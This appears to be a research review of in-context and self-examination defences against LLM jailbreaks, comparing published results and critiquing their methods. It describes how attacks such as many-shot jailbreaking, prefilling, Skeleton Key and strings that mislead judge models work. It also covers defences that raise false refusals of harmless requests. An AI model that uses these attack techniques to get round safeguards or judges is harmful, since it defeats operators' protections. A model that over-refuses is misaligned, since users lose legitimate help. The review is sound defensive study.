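Chen and colleagues call this a proof, but it only shows what would follow if examples acted like a training step. The derivation is also meant to explain why the attack gets stronger with more examples, yet its formula divides by $N$, so it averages the examples' contributions instead of adding them. Sixteen similar examples would move the activations no further than one, unless $\eta$ also grew with $N$, and the derivation gives no reason why it should.

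### The measured drift

The measurements by Chen and colleagues do not depend on this derivation. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful query and recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the final token. They mapped the results in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They fitted the map to harmful and harmless prompts presented on their own, so that its axes would mainly reflect the difference between the two.

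With one example, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts, and the models refused. With 16, the activations formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. The clusters for 2, 4 and 8 examples lay in order between these two.

This is good evidence that harmful examples gradually change how the model represents the request. It is weaker evidence about the cause. The evidence account also predicts a gradual shift, since each example would move more weight to the harmful component. Part of the movement might also come from the prompt getting longer and more repetitive, because the map comes from prompts without examples. Running the same test with harmless examples would help measure that part. To test the fine-tuning account in particular, one could fine-tune a copy of the model on the same 16 examples and check whether its activations move in the same direction.

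### What an example after the query can change

Chen and colleagues use the fine-tuning account to justify their own defence, SafeEnd, which adds one refused request after the user's query. They argue that the refusal produces an opposing shift in the activations at the query:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

Read literally, this cannot be right for the models they tested, because Llama and Qwen use causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activations of the query's tokens are therefore fixed before the refusal appears. The formula from Dherin and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Later text does not change the attention output at an earlier token, so $\delta$ and the equivalent change in weights are both zero.

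An appended refusal can still affect the response. The model predicts the first word of its response from the final token of the prompt, which can draw on the harmful examples, the query and the refusal together. The shift that Chen and colleagues describe could happen at that token. The model can also copy wording from the nearby refusal. Because the appended example includes its own request, the model might treat that as the latest request and refuse something the user never asked for.

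Any of these effects could stop a jailbreak, but only the shift at the final token resembles Chen and colleagues' explanation. They measured the drift using only harmful examples, so their map does not show whether the refusal moves the final token back. SafeEnd's strong results therefore show that the method worked in their tests, but not that the fine-tuning explanation is correct.

The in-context defence places its example refusals before the query, so they can change the activations of the query as well as those of the final token.

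### Attention to the harmful request

Another line of work looks at which parts of the prompt the final token draws on. The attention layer divides a fixed total among the earlier tokens. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured the share that goes to the harmful request as the model starts to respond, then divided it by the share the request gets without a jailbreak. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of a suffix search to about 0.3 by the end. Three other models showed a similar fall, which the researchers call attention slipping.

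They found the same pattern with in-context attacks. They started with prompts containing eight harmful examples and replaced different proportions of the text around the request with a placeholder. The more of the examples they left intact, the more often the attack worked and the less attention the request received. Replacing text instead of deleting it helps rule out prompt length as the explanation, although a row of placeholders may also attract less attention than real sentences.

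To test whether the loss of attention matters, Hu and colleagues altered the attention calculation so that each token's attention was concentrated on fewer parts of the prompt. On a set of jailbreaks that had all worked before, this cut the success rate to an average of 51% across the four models. This suggests that attention plays some part, but the researchers give two possible explanations. The change might bring attention back to the harmful request, so that the model refuses, or it might concentrate attention on the surrounding text, so that the model loses track of the request and writes something harmless.

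Attention slipping cannot fully explain the effect of demonstrations. Refusals placed in the prompt also compete with the request for attention, yet they make the model more likely to refuse. The effect must therefore depend on what the model learns from the examples as well as on how much attention they take from the request.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Each harmful example in an in-context attack shows both that the assistant complies with requests and that it complies with harmful ones. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers. These should make a model more likely to answer harmful requests if it learns a general habit of complying, and should make no difference if only examples of harmful compliance affect it.

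The experiments tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests, with two random draws of examples for each. A trained classifier decided whether each response was a refusal, and every other response counted as compliance. This is a looser measure than attack success, since a response that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker.

With the total number of examples fixed, compliance generally rose with the harmful share in three of the models, so the two kinds of example were clearly not interchangeable. GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to either kind. To isolate the effect of the harmless examples, Dai and Patel then held the number of harmful ones at 8, 16 or 32 and fitted

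$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \ln(N_b + 1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of complying, $N_h$ the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. The last column below uses their values of $\beta_2$ to work out what adding 31 harmless examples would do to the odds of complying with a harmful request.

| Model | Compliance with no examples | $\beta_2$ | Change in odds from 31 harmless examples |
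|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | Down 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | Down 50% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | No significant change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | Up 12% |

In Llama and Gemma, ordinary helpful conversation unrelated to safety partly offset the harmful examples. Dai and Patel suggest that it reinforces the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. That would fit the evidence account if the safe component were the more likely source of such conversation. The OLMo results fit the simpler idea that only harmful examples matter. This difference between models does not follow from either account, and the fine-tuning account cannot be used to predict whether a harmless example should push towards refusal or away from it.

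With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied with harmful requests 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. Harmless conversation might therefore be useful in a defence, but Dai and Patel leave that possibility for later work.

OLMo's developers also released versions of the model from earlier in its training, so Dai and Patel could see when the effect of harmless examples disappeared. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so harmless examples made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. $\beta_2$ was close to zero after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. It stayed there after a final round of reinforcement learning.

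Preference optimisation seems to have taught OLMo to separate being helpful from answering harmful requests. But the comparison covers only one model family and cannot show whether the training method or its data made the difference. It also doesn't explain why harmless examples made Llama and Gemma safer but had almost no effect on the finished OLMo.

Dai and Patel examined whether models that copy the examples' style also copy their behaviour. They began every example answer with the same word or phrase. When it was "Answer:", Llama began 87% of its refusals with it. When it was a cheerful offer to help, Llama began about half its refusals with it. Gemma almost never began a refusal with the offer, but began about half of its compliant responses with it. For Llama at least, the opening words are a poor guide to whether the model will refuse. None of the examples were refusals, so the study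 does not directly test the in-context defence, but it makes it more plausible that a model could copy a refusal phrase and then answer anyway.

The final experiment varied the order of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the query. Moving them to the start lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, with almost no change in GPT-OSS. Placing them in the middle, with harmless examples on either side, gave nearly the same result as the start, so the effect of order depended on whether harmful examples were close to the query.

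## Which examples to use and where to place them

Zeming Wei and colleagues proposed an in-context defence that puts the same few example refusals before every query. Researchers have since moved the refusals to the end of the prompt, fetched examples that resemble the suspected attack, reworded the refusals, mixed them with ordinary helpful answers, and replaced them with rules written by language models. In tests, several of these changes made the defence much stronger, but some also made models refuse far more harmless questions.

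### One refusal after the query

Chen and colleagues use a single demonstration in SafeEnd, their defence against many-shot jailbreaking. The request is "How can I bypass system security checks?" and the response is "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." If $C$ is the text the attacker has supplied, $x$ the query and $S$ the demonstration, the model receives

$$[\,C, x, S\,].$$

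The same pair follows every query, so a refused request about security checks would also come after a customer's question about descaling a kettle.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the demonstration's position matters by placing it at different points in the prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct requests from HarmBench and measured the share that got a harmful response.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot attack | Crescendo |
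|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the attacker's text | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the query | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Moving one example refusal from the start to the end reduced the many-shot attack's success far more than adding refusals did. One refusal at the start cut the attack's success rate by 5.5 percentage points, and the ordinary in-context defence, which used ten refusals, cut it by 8.5 points. One refusal at the end cut it by 59.3 points.

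The middle position is mainly useful as a comparison, because a many-shot attack usually arrives as one message and the operator would have to find a place to split it. The experiment does not test a more informative position, after the harmful examples but just before the final query. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples have the most influence when they come last, so a refusal in that position might work nearly as well. If it did not, that would show the refusal has to follow the query itself.

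SafeEnd also worked on two commercial models. X-Teaming, in the table below, is an attack in which several cooperating agents plan a conversation and adjust it as they go.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Ten refusals, ordinary defence | One refusal after the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Many-shot | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | Crescendo | 46.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | X-Teaming | 89.3% | 88.0% | 0.0% |
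| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Many-shot | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crescendo | 57.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | X-Teaming | 36.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |

Across four models and two sets of requests, the multi-turn attacks Crescendo and X-Teaming never succeeded against SafeEnd. Many-shot attacks, which the researchers designed SafeEnd to stop, succeeded between 3.5% and 4.9% of the time, whether the rate without SafeEnd was 10% or 96%. A judge that wrongly flagged a few harmless responses could explain why the rate never fell to zero, but the same judge flagged nothing in the multi-turn tests. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this odd pattern.

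The length of the many-shot attack is also unclear. Chen and colleagues label the main results 32-shot, but elsewhere they give 63.5% as Llama's rate at 64 shots. They also say Qwen2.5-7B's rate rises to 39.5% as the attack grows from 32 to 256 shots, but 39.5% is also its rate in the main results. The main results may therefore show each model's worst case over several lengths. This would not weaken the case for SafeEnd, which kept the attack's success rate at about 4% or less at every length they tried.

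### How the model gets back to the question

With SafeEnd, the user's query is no longer the latest request in the prompt, and Chen and colleagues do not explain what makes the model return to it. The operator could quote the whole demonstration inside the user's message, or present it as two extra turns and then ask the model for another response. These formats might have quite different effects.

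The model evidently did return to the query most of the time. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, which could not have happened if it had kept responding to the request about security checks. The attack results are less informative on this point, because the judge would count a successful defence even if the model ignored the harmful query and repeated the refusal that came before it. That outcome is safe, but an operator would want to know whether the model had recognised the harmful query or lost track of it, because a model that loses track could do the same with a harmless question.

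Chen and colleagues found small increases in false refusals on the two open models they checked. On XSTest, Llama's rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On OKTest, another set of harmless requests, Llama's rose from 8.0% to 8.4% and Qwen's doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. They did not report false refusals for GPT-4o or Gemini. The demonstration added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query on Llama.

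Crescendo and X-Teaming revise their messages after seeing the model's replies, so those attackers could react to a refusal. But no experiment tested an attacker who knew the appended example or searched for prompts that work despite it. SafeEnd uses one fixed, published demonstration, so an attacker could easily prepare for it. Chen and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive adversaries.

### A warning in place of an example

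A refusal at the end of the prompt may work mainly because of its position, and other text may work as well there. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They tested two defences against a prompt with 205 harmful examples, on requests involving deception. Refusals placed before the prompt cut the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. A written warning about jailbreaks, placed both before and after the prompt, cut it to 2%. Shorter attacks gave similar results.

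The warning contained no demonstration, yet it did about as well as SafeEnd did in its own tests. Because the warning came both before and after the prompt, the experiment does not show which half was responsible. Xie and colleagues found that their self-reminder worked worst when it came only after the query, which seems to contradict the SafeEnd results. But their attacks were single role-play prompts, so a reminder at the start was still fairly close to the model's response. In a prompt with 205 examples, the opening text is much farther away.

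A fair test would compare a refusal, a warning and unrelated text of the same length, each placed in the same position after the query. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning affects responses to harmless queries and leave that to future work.

### Fetching examples that match the attack

In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), Taiye Chen, Zeming Wei and colleagues kept the examples before the query but chose different ones for each query. Wei also proposed the original in-context defence. They first showed that fixed examples gave limited protection against Skeleton Key, an attack that persuades the model to adopt a looser policy on harmful requests. Examples of ordinary refusals cut the attack's average success rate on three open models from 53.4% to about 41%. Examples of the model refusing a different jailbreak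 cut it to 42.5%, so they helped no more than ordinary refusals.

Their method, Safety Context Retrieval, keeps a large store of refused requests and works as follows:

1. Fill the store with plain harmful requests and their refusals. The researchers used 50,000 pairs from WildJailbreak, a public dataset.
2. When someone reports a new attack $a$, apply it to a batch of harmful requests $p_1, \ldots, p_n$. Pair each disguised request $a(p_j)$ with a refusal $r_j$ that a well-behaved model wrote for the plain request $p_j$, and add the pairs to the store.
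3. When a query $q$ arrives, use an embedding model to turn it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Compare this vector with those of the stored requests and take the $K$ most similar pairs, $c_1, \ldots, c_K$.
4. Give the model $[\,c_1, \ldots, c_K, q\,]$.

Step 2 borrows the refusal from the plain request because a model that falls for a new jailbreak cannot supply a refusal of it.

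The results below are averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Like PAIR, the TAP attack uses another model to rewrite the prompt, but it explores several branches of rewrites and drops the weak ones. ReNeLLM hides the request in another task, such as filling in a table. For each of the last three attacks, the researchers added 100 examples of that attack to the store and tested on another 100.

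| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred suffix | 34.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| In-context attack, 50 examples | 45.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR | 33.3% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP | 29.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
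| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

Retrieval beat fixed refusals in every row. It helped least against PAIR, whose prompts are stories and scenarios written from scratch for each request, so the retriever has no common template to match. It also helped some models much more than others. Skeleton Key's success rate fell from 52.0% to 10.2% on Llama, but only from 42.9% to 32.6% on Qwen. With about 100 prompts per test, a rate near 33% is uncertain by roughly nine points either way, so the improvement on Qwen could be small.

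Some of the benefit may come from the instructions around the examples. The researchers' sample prompt opens with an instruction to be safe and ethical, introduces the examples as things the model should not do, and repeats the instruction just before the query. This is close to a self-reminder with examples inside it. The researchers did not test the same instructions without the retrieved examples.

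### What retrieval needs to recognise

This defence relies on somebody noticing a new attack and adding it to the store. Until then, the model gets refusals on similar subjects but none that show the new disguise. The defence also relies on the retriever matching later uses of the attack to the right examples. In the tests, with only 8 to 16 examples of ReNeLLM or Skeleton Key among as many as 50,000 other pairs, nearly all the examples the retriever fetched for those attacks were of the right type.

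That accuracy is easier to achieve when an attack uses the same wording each time, because the test prompts then share long passages with the stored ones. Attacks that kept the idea but reworded the template would be a harder test. Taiye Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may struggle with very new attacks and that retrieval can go wrong on complex or ambiguous prompts. They also recommend having people check the automatically written refusals before adding them to the store.

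The same matching could cause false refusals. The retriever fetches the most similar refused requests for every query, including harmless ones. If a programmer asks how to kill a stuck process, it might place four refusals of requests about killing people before the question. Once the store contains ReNeLLM prompts, someone who wants help with an ordinary table might get examples in which the model refuses to fill in tables. A fixed set of refusals would rarely be so similar to the user's question.

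The researchers did not use XSTest or a similar test to check for the most probable side effect, which is refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They measured programming, mathematics and general knowledge, where the changes were mixed. On a programming test, Llama's score fell from 61.6% to 57.3%, while Qwen's rose from 67.1% to 78.7%. The questions in these tests are unlikely to resemble harmful requests, so the scores provide little evidence about that side effect.

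### Refusals that begin as compliance

Some attacks defeat refusals that come at the start of a response. In a prefilling attack, for example, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's response, typically a phrase of agreement, and the model has to continue from there. A demonstration in which the model refuses at once doesn't show it how to refuse after such an opening.

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, therefore used demonstrations that start by agreeing and then turn to refusal. One response begins "Sure, here is how to do it. However, I rethink and I cannot assist". They call this an adversative structure, after the grammatical term for words such as "however". In their stronger version, the turn comes at different distances from the start, so the model does not learn to make it at only one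 position.

They tested nine open models with six tokens already written. The table gives results for five of these models with the stronger version, scored by a judging model. SORRY-Bench has 450 unsafe requests on 45 topics.

| Model | AdvBench: no defence | AdvBench: plain refusals | AdvBench: agree, then refuse | SORRY-Bench: no defence | SORRY-Bench: agree, then refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
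| Falcon-7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 0.2% | 69.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 91.3% | 86.0% | 4.0% | 64.4% | 49.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.0% | 68.2% | 62.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% | 74.7% | 71.6% |

On AdvBench, plain refusals did almost nothing for four of the five models, while adversative refusals nearly stopped the attack on three. Most of this benefit disappears on SORRY-Bench. Xue and colleagues note that this kind of defence is often sensitive to how closely the examples resemble the query. That would explain the gap if the demonstrations are more like AdvBench's requests than SORRY-Bench's, which are more varied. An operator cannot expect users' requests to resemble the examples, so the SORRY-Bench results are probably the better guide.

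The adversative examples also helped less when the attacker wrote a longer opening for the response. On Mistral, they cut attack success on AdvBench from 90.0% to 18.9% when the opening was two tokens long, but only from 95.8% to 65.6% when it was eight. Combining the prefilled opening with other jailbreaks weakened the defence too. On requests from JailbreakBench, attack success rose from 10% to between 72% and 78% against defended Vicuna-7B, and from zero to between 30% and 59% against defended Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the added jailbreak.

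The researchers let the models write at most 65 tokens, which is enough to see whether a response turns to refusal early on, but not whether the model later returns to the harmful task. Judging responses by matching refusal phrases instead of using a judging model raised the attack's apparent success rate on undefended Llama-3.1-8B from 22.9% to 73.1%. Llama often finished the attacker's sentence and then stopped, so its response contained neither a refusal nor any useful harmful material.

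The main side effect, which the paper's title refers to, is that models given the adversative examples refused many more harmless queries. Larger models were no better. Xue and colleagues call the problem serious and plot the refusal rates for each model, but do not give exact numbers.

It is also unclear who would use this defence. The attack mostly threatens open models, which users run themselves, so they can delete the demonstrations. The defence would mainly help a service that lets customers write the start of the model's response.

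### Mixing refusals with helpful answers

If a prompt full of refusals makes a model too cautious, adding some harmless requests with helpful answers may help. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, tested this on two versions of LLaVA-Med, an open model that answers questions about medical images. False refusals matter here because doctors need answers about scans. Harmful requests include asking how to use a scan for insurance fraud.

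Medical specialists are expensive, so the researchers had language models write the demonstrations. GPT-4o wrote the harmless questions and answers. It would not write harmful questions, so the researchers got those from a model without safety training and added refusals as the answers. They then tested the models on harmful and harmless questions about 660 images, varying the number of refusals in the prompt.

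| Refusals in the prompt | Version 1: answers to harmful questions | Version 1: refusals of harmless questions | Version 1.5: answers to harmful questions | Version 1.5: refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% | 2.1% | 61.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% | 44.8% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 22.8% | 42.6% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 21.3% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% | 47.3% | 4.7% |

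Two refusals made version 1 much safer, but it then declined almost a third of harmless medical questions. Adding more refusals eases this problem, as the researchers conclude, but beyond four the model also answers more harmful questions. Both rates move back towards those of the undefended model, as if the examples were losing their influence. The theorem from Zeming Wei and colleagues suggests instead that more refusals should make a model safer. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that a small model handles long prompts poorly, but the researchers did not test this.

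A simple comparison shows whether the examples do anything more than raise refusals across the board. Suppose a filter rejects queries at random. Let $h$ be the share of harmful questions that the undefended model answers, $h'$ the share it answers with the defence, and $r$ the undefended model's false refusal rate. To match the defence on harmful questions, the random filter would have to reject a fraction $1 - h'/h$ of all queries, and its false refusal rate would be

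$$1 - (1-r)\frac{h'}{h}.$$

For version 1 with four refusals, this comes to 82%, compared with the 22.8% the researchers measured. For version 1.5, it is 33%, compared with 4.6%. The examples help both models tell harmful questions from harmless ones, though version 1 makes many mistakes.

Examples of helpful answers to harmless questions had a small protective effect of their own. With 16 of these examples and no refusals, version 1 answered 60.8% of harmful questions instead of 72.6%, and its false refusals did not increase. Dai and Patel found that harmless examples had a protective effect on Llama and Gemma too.

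Mixing refusals and helpful answers within a total of four examples let the researchers trade safety against false refusals, but the result depended heavily on order. Once again, the examples closest to the query had the most influence. When the refusals came last, the model was safest but also refused harmless questions most often. When the helpful answers came last, it refused harmless questions least often but had almost no protection. The researchers adopted a random order because it gave results in between.

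These rates come from searching the responses for words such as "sorry" and "illegal", so they may be inaccurate. For example, a sound medical answer that mentioned something illegal would count as a refusal.

### Rules written through rounds of attack and defence

In all these methods, people decide what the examples should show. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, instead had language models work this out by playing against each other. The finished defence is a system prompt of written rules, called insights, with no demonstrations.

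The game begins with 80 jailbreak prompts that people wrote. In each round:

1. The defended model responds to the prompts, and an evaluator sorts them into successes and failures.
2. An attacking model compares each failed prompt with a similar successful one, works out why the successful one got through, and rewrites the failed prompt accordingly. It has up to three tries.
3. A defending model takes the prompts that succeeded. For each, it writes a milder version that the defended model would refuse, compares the two, and drafts advice that might have prevented the harmful response.
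4. The researchers' program keeps the advice that works when the defended model tries the prompt again. It condenses this advice into the system prompt for the next round.

The defending model also writes rules against excessive caution, based on harmless XSTest questions that the defended model refused. Zhou and colleagues ran ten rounds of the game and then tested the resulting prompts with ten kinds of attack. They measured false refusals on 200 XSTest questions not used in the game.

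| Model | Measure | No defence | Ordinary in-context defence | Rules without the attacking model | Rules after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Attack success | 40.7% | 20.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | False refusals | 32.5% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Attack success | 75.6% | 71.3% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B | False refusals | 36.5% | 36.5% | 55.5% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | Attack success | 64.5% | 59.3% | 55.7% | 50.6% |
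| Vicuna-7B | False refusals | 37.0% | 44.0% | 59.5% | 53.5% |

The rules worked extremely well on GPT-3.5 and much less well on the two smaller models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 understands the instructions better. The game itself contributed little, since rules based only on the original 80 prompts, with no attacking model, already gave most of the improvement. Ten rounds of the game then helped a little on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna and slightly hurt on Mistral. The later rounds reduced false refusals, but in every case these stayed far above the undefended rate.

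To match the ten-round rules on attack success, the random filter would have to refuse about 51% of harmless questions on both Mistral and Vicuna. With the rules, Mistral refused 51.5% and Vicuna 53.5%, which is no better than chance. This comparison is a little unfair to the rules, because XSTest questions are meant to look harmful and a random filter would refuse ordinary questions just as often. The rules hardly affected general knowledge scores, so they probably do less damage to everyday use than a random filter would. On GPT-3.5, the rules did far better than the random filter, which would have had to refuse 99% of harmless questions.

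In these tests, the ordinary in-context defence had little effect on the rate of false refusals in GPT-3.5 and none in Mistral, but raised it by 7 percentage points in Vicuna and from 30.5% to 48.0% in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3 resisted nearly all the attacks under every defence, so the in-context defence made it almost no safer.

The rules stop changing once the game ends. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a fairly static attacker and may not suit one who keeps adapting. When they used the game's attacking methods to improve a new set of jailbreak prompts, the improved prompts still succeeded 79.7% of the time against defended Mistral and 76.8% against defended Vicuna.

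## Asking a language model whether a response is harmful

An operator can also leave the prompt unchanged and ask a language model whether the finished response is harmful, a method called self-examination. This needs no training data, only a second call to a model the operator may already be running.

### The procedure

In its basic form, the check has three steps:

1. The model answers the user's message as usual, and the system holds the response back.
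2. The system opens a new conversation with the same model or a different one, pastes in the response, and asks whether the text is harmful.
3. If the judge answers no, the user gets the original response. If it answers yes, the user gets a standard refusal.

Suppose a role-play jailbreak has made the company's chatbot write a phishing email. If the system then asks in the same conversation whether the email is harmful, the role play is still in the context and could affect the verdict too. If it asks in a new conversation, the judge reads the email without the role play.

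The judge also has the advantage of reading the whole response before it writes anything. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024) point out in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* that a model answering a prompt can open with a phrase of agreement before there is anything harmful to refuse, which makes a harmful continuation more likely.

The judge doesn't see the request, which often shows what a text is for. It may therefore let through a competent phishing email, which looks much like a real message from a bank, or block a threatening letter written for a crime novel, which can look like a real threat.

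### LLM Self Defense

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested the basic procedure on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each model and had both models judge both sets. They asked the judge whether the text contained harmful content, placing the question either before or after the text.

| Judge | Model that wrote the responses | Harmful responses flagged, question last | Harmless responses flagged, question first | Harmless responses flagged, question last |
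|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 80% | 38% |

Putting the question after the response made little difference to how many harmful responses the judges flagged, but it greatly reduced Llama 2's false positives. With the question first, Llama 2 flagged instructions for opening a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues think the question made the model overcautious before it had read the response. Even with the question last, Llama 2 would have blocked more than a third of GPT-3.5's harmless responses, so a model that judges its own responses well may not judge another model's well.

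The evidence is too thin to support the researchers' conclusion that the method cuts attack success to virtually zero. A result of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 89%. The researchers also hand-picked Llama 2's harmful responses, keeping only the explicitly harmful ones, which are the easiest to recognise. They tried to reproduce the optimised suffix attack of Zou and colleagues but could not get the search to work, so they did not test the judges on the responses that attack produces.

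No whole number of responses out of 50 gives the 9% figure. That figure and the reported accuracy of 94.6% are consistent with four errors in 43 harmless responses, so a few responses seem to be missing from the count. Llama 2 did not always answer yes or no, and the researchers sorted its answers by hand, which may explain the missing responses.

### Judging the request, the response or both

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, ran the suffix attack with 100 requests from AdvBench. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 95% of requests for Vicuna, 89% for Mistral and 45% for Llama 2. They then asked Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 or GPT-4 to judge the request, the response or both. Attack success fell to nearly zero in all three arrangements.

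This means a suffix can get Vicuna to answer a harmful request without stopping it from recognising the request as harmful. The researchers counted any response without refusal words as a successful attack, which probably overstates the success rates without a defence. This matters less for the defended rates, which could only be so low if the judges blocked nearly every response that was not already a refusal.

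A judge that reads the request may be reacting partly to the suffix rather than the harm. Brown and colleagues attached a trained suffix to harmless requests. GPT-4 rejected 68% of them, and every other prompted judge rejected all of them. Without a suffix, no judge rejected more than 2%. A judge that relied on the suffix would have the same weakness as the early filters for improbable wording.

The researchers also attacked the judge. If the judge read the request, they could put a string there meant to mislead both models. If it read only the response, they had to get the first model to repeat a misleading string in its answer. The table shows the results with Vicuna in both roles. The rates are shares of the 100 requests, and the third column gives the best result from several ways of searching for the string.

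| What the judge reads | Attack aimed only at the first model | Attack on both models through the request | Attack on the judge through the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0% | 59% | Not possible |
| Response | 0% | Not possible | 67% |
| Both | 3% | 49% | 21% |

A new conversation does not fully separate the judge from the attacker. In the response-only test, the first model gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests, and the judge let all of these answers through. Showing the judge both the request and the response helped against this attack but exposed the judge to the other one.

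All these rates are still below the 95% for undefended Vicuna, and the rate was much lower, at most 10%, when GPT-4 checked the responses. However, the researchers could not run their search on GPT-4 itself, because the search requires the model's weights. They describe their attacks as baselines and expect that stronger ones exist.

### A separate reasoning model as judge

An operator can also use a more capable model as the judge. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it the user's query, the response and a written safety policy, and asked for a verdict of safe or harmful. They compared this check with four other defences on six open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 74 jailbreak prompts per model.

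The check was the most effective defense overall. It reduced the share of prompts on which attacks succeeded to 0% on Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, and to about 9.5% on Llama 3.2 1B. By comparison, attacks on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded about 42% of the time with an input filter and 39% with safety instructions in the system prompt.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the judge. The tests without a defence used different and simpler prompts, so subtracting one rate from the other would not measure the judge's effect. In those tests, Qwen3-4B produced no usable responses to the jailbreak prompts, and the researchers count silence as safe. Its 0% rate with the judge may therefore be weak evidence of the judge's effect. The researchers also give no false refusal rate, so the judge may just have blocked too much.

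The defence that did best in Jaiswal and colleagues' results was a separate model that read each response and decided whether to release it. Because this defence is external, the results do not support their conclusion that a model's own refusal mechanisms are more robust than external filters.

### Repeating the text

Zhang and colleagues suspect that asking an aligned model a yes-or-no question is the wrong way to check whether a response is harmful. Safety training teaches a model to refuse to write harmful text, but not necessarily to label such text as harmful. In one of their examples, Claude 2.1 answered that it lacked the context to judge a set of violent threats, yet refused to repeat them.

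Their method, PARDEN, asks the model to repeat its own response and checks whether it does. The system pastes the response into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat it safely. It then compares the copy with the original using BLEU, a score that researchers developed for machine translation:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_n w_n \ln p_n\Big).$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the copy that also appear in the original, $w_n$ is the weight for sequences of that length, and BP is a penalty for copies that are too short. A perfect copy scores 1, while a refusal scores much lower because it shares few words with the original. If the score is below a threshold $t$, the system treats the response as harmful. Raising $t$ catches more harmful responses but blocks more harmless ones.

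On Llama 2 7B, the average score was 0.95 for harmless responses and 0.44 for harmful ones. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful responses, PARDEN wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, compared with 24.8% when the same model was asked a yes-or-no question at the same detection rate. The first 60 tokens of the copy separated harmless from harmful responses about as well as a full copy.

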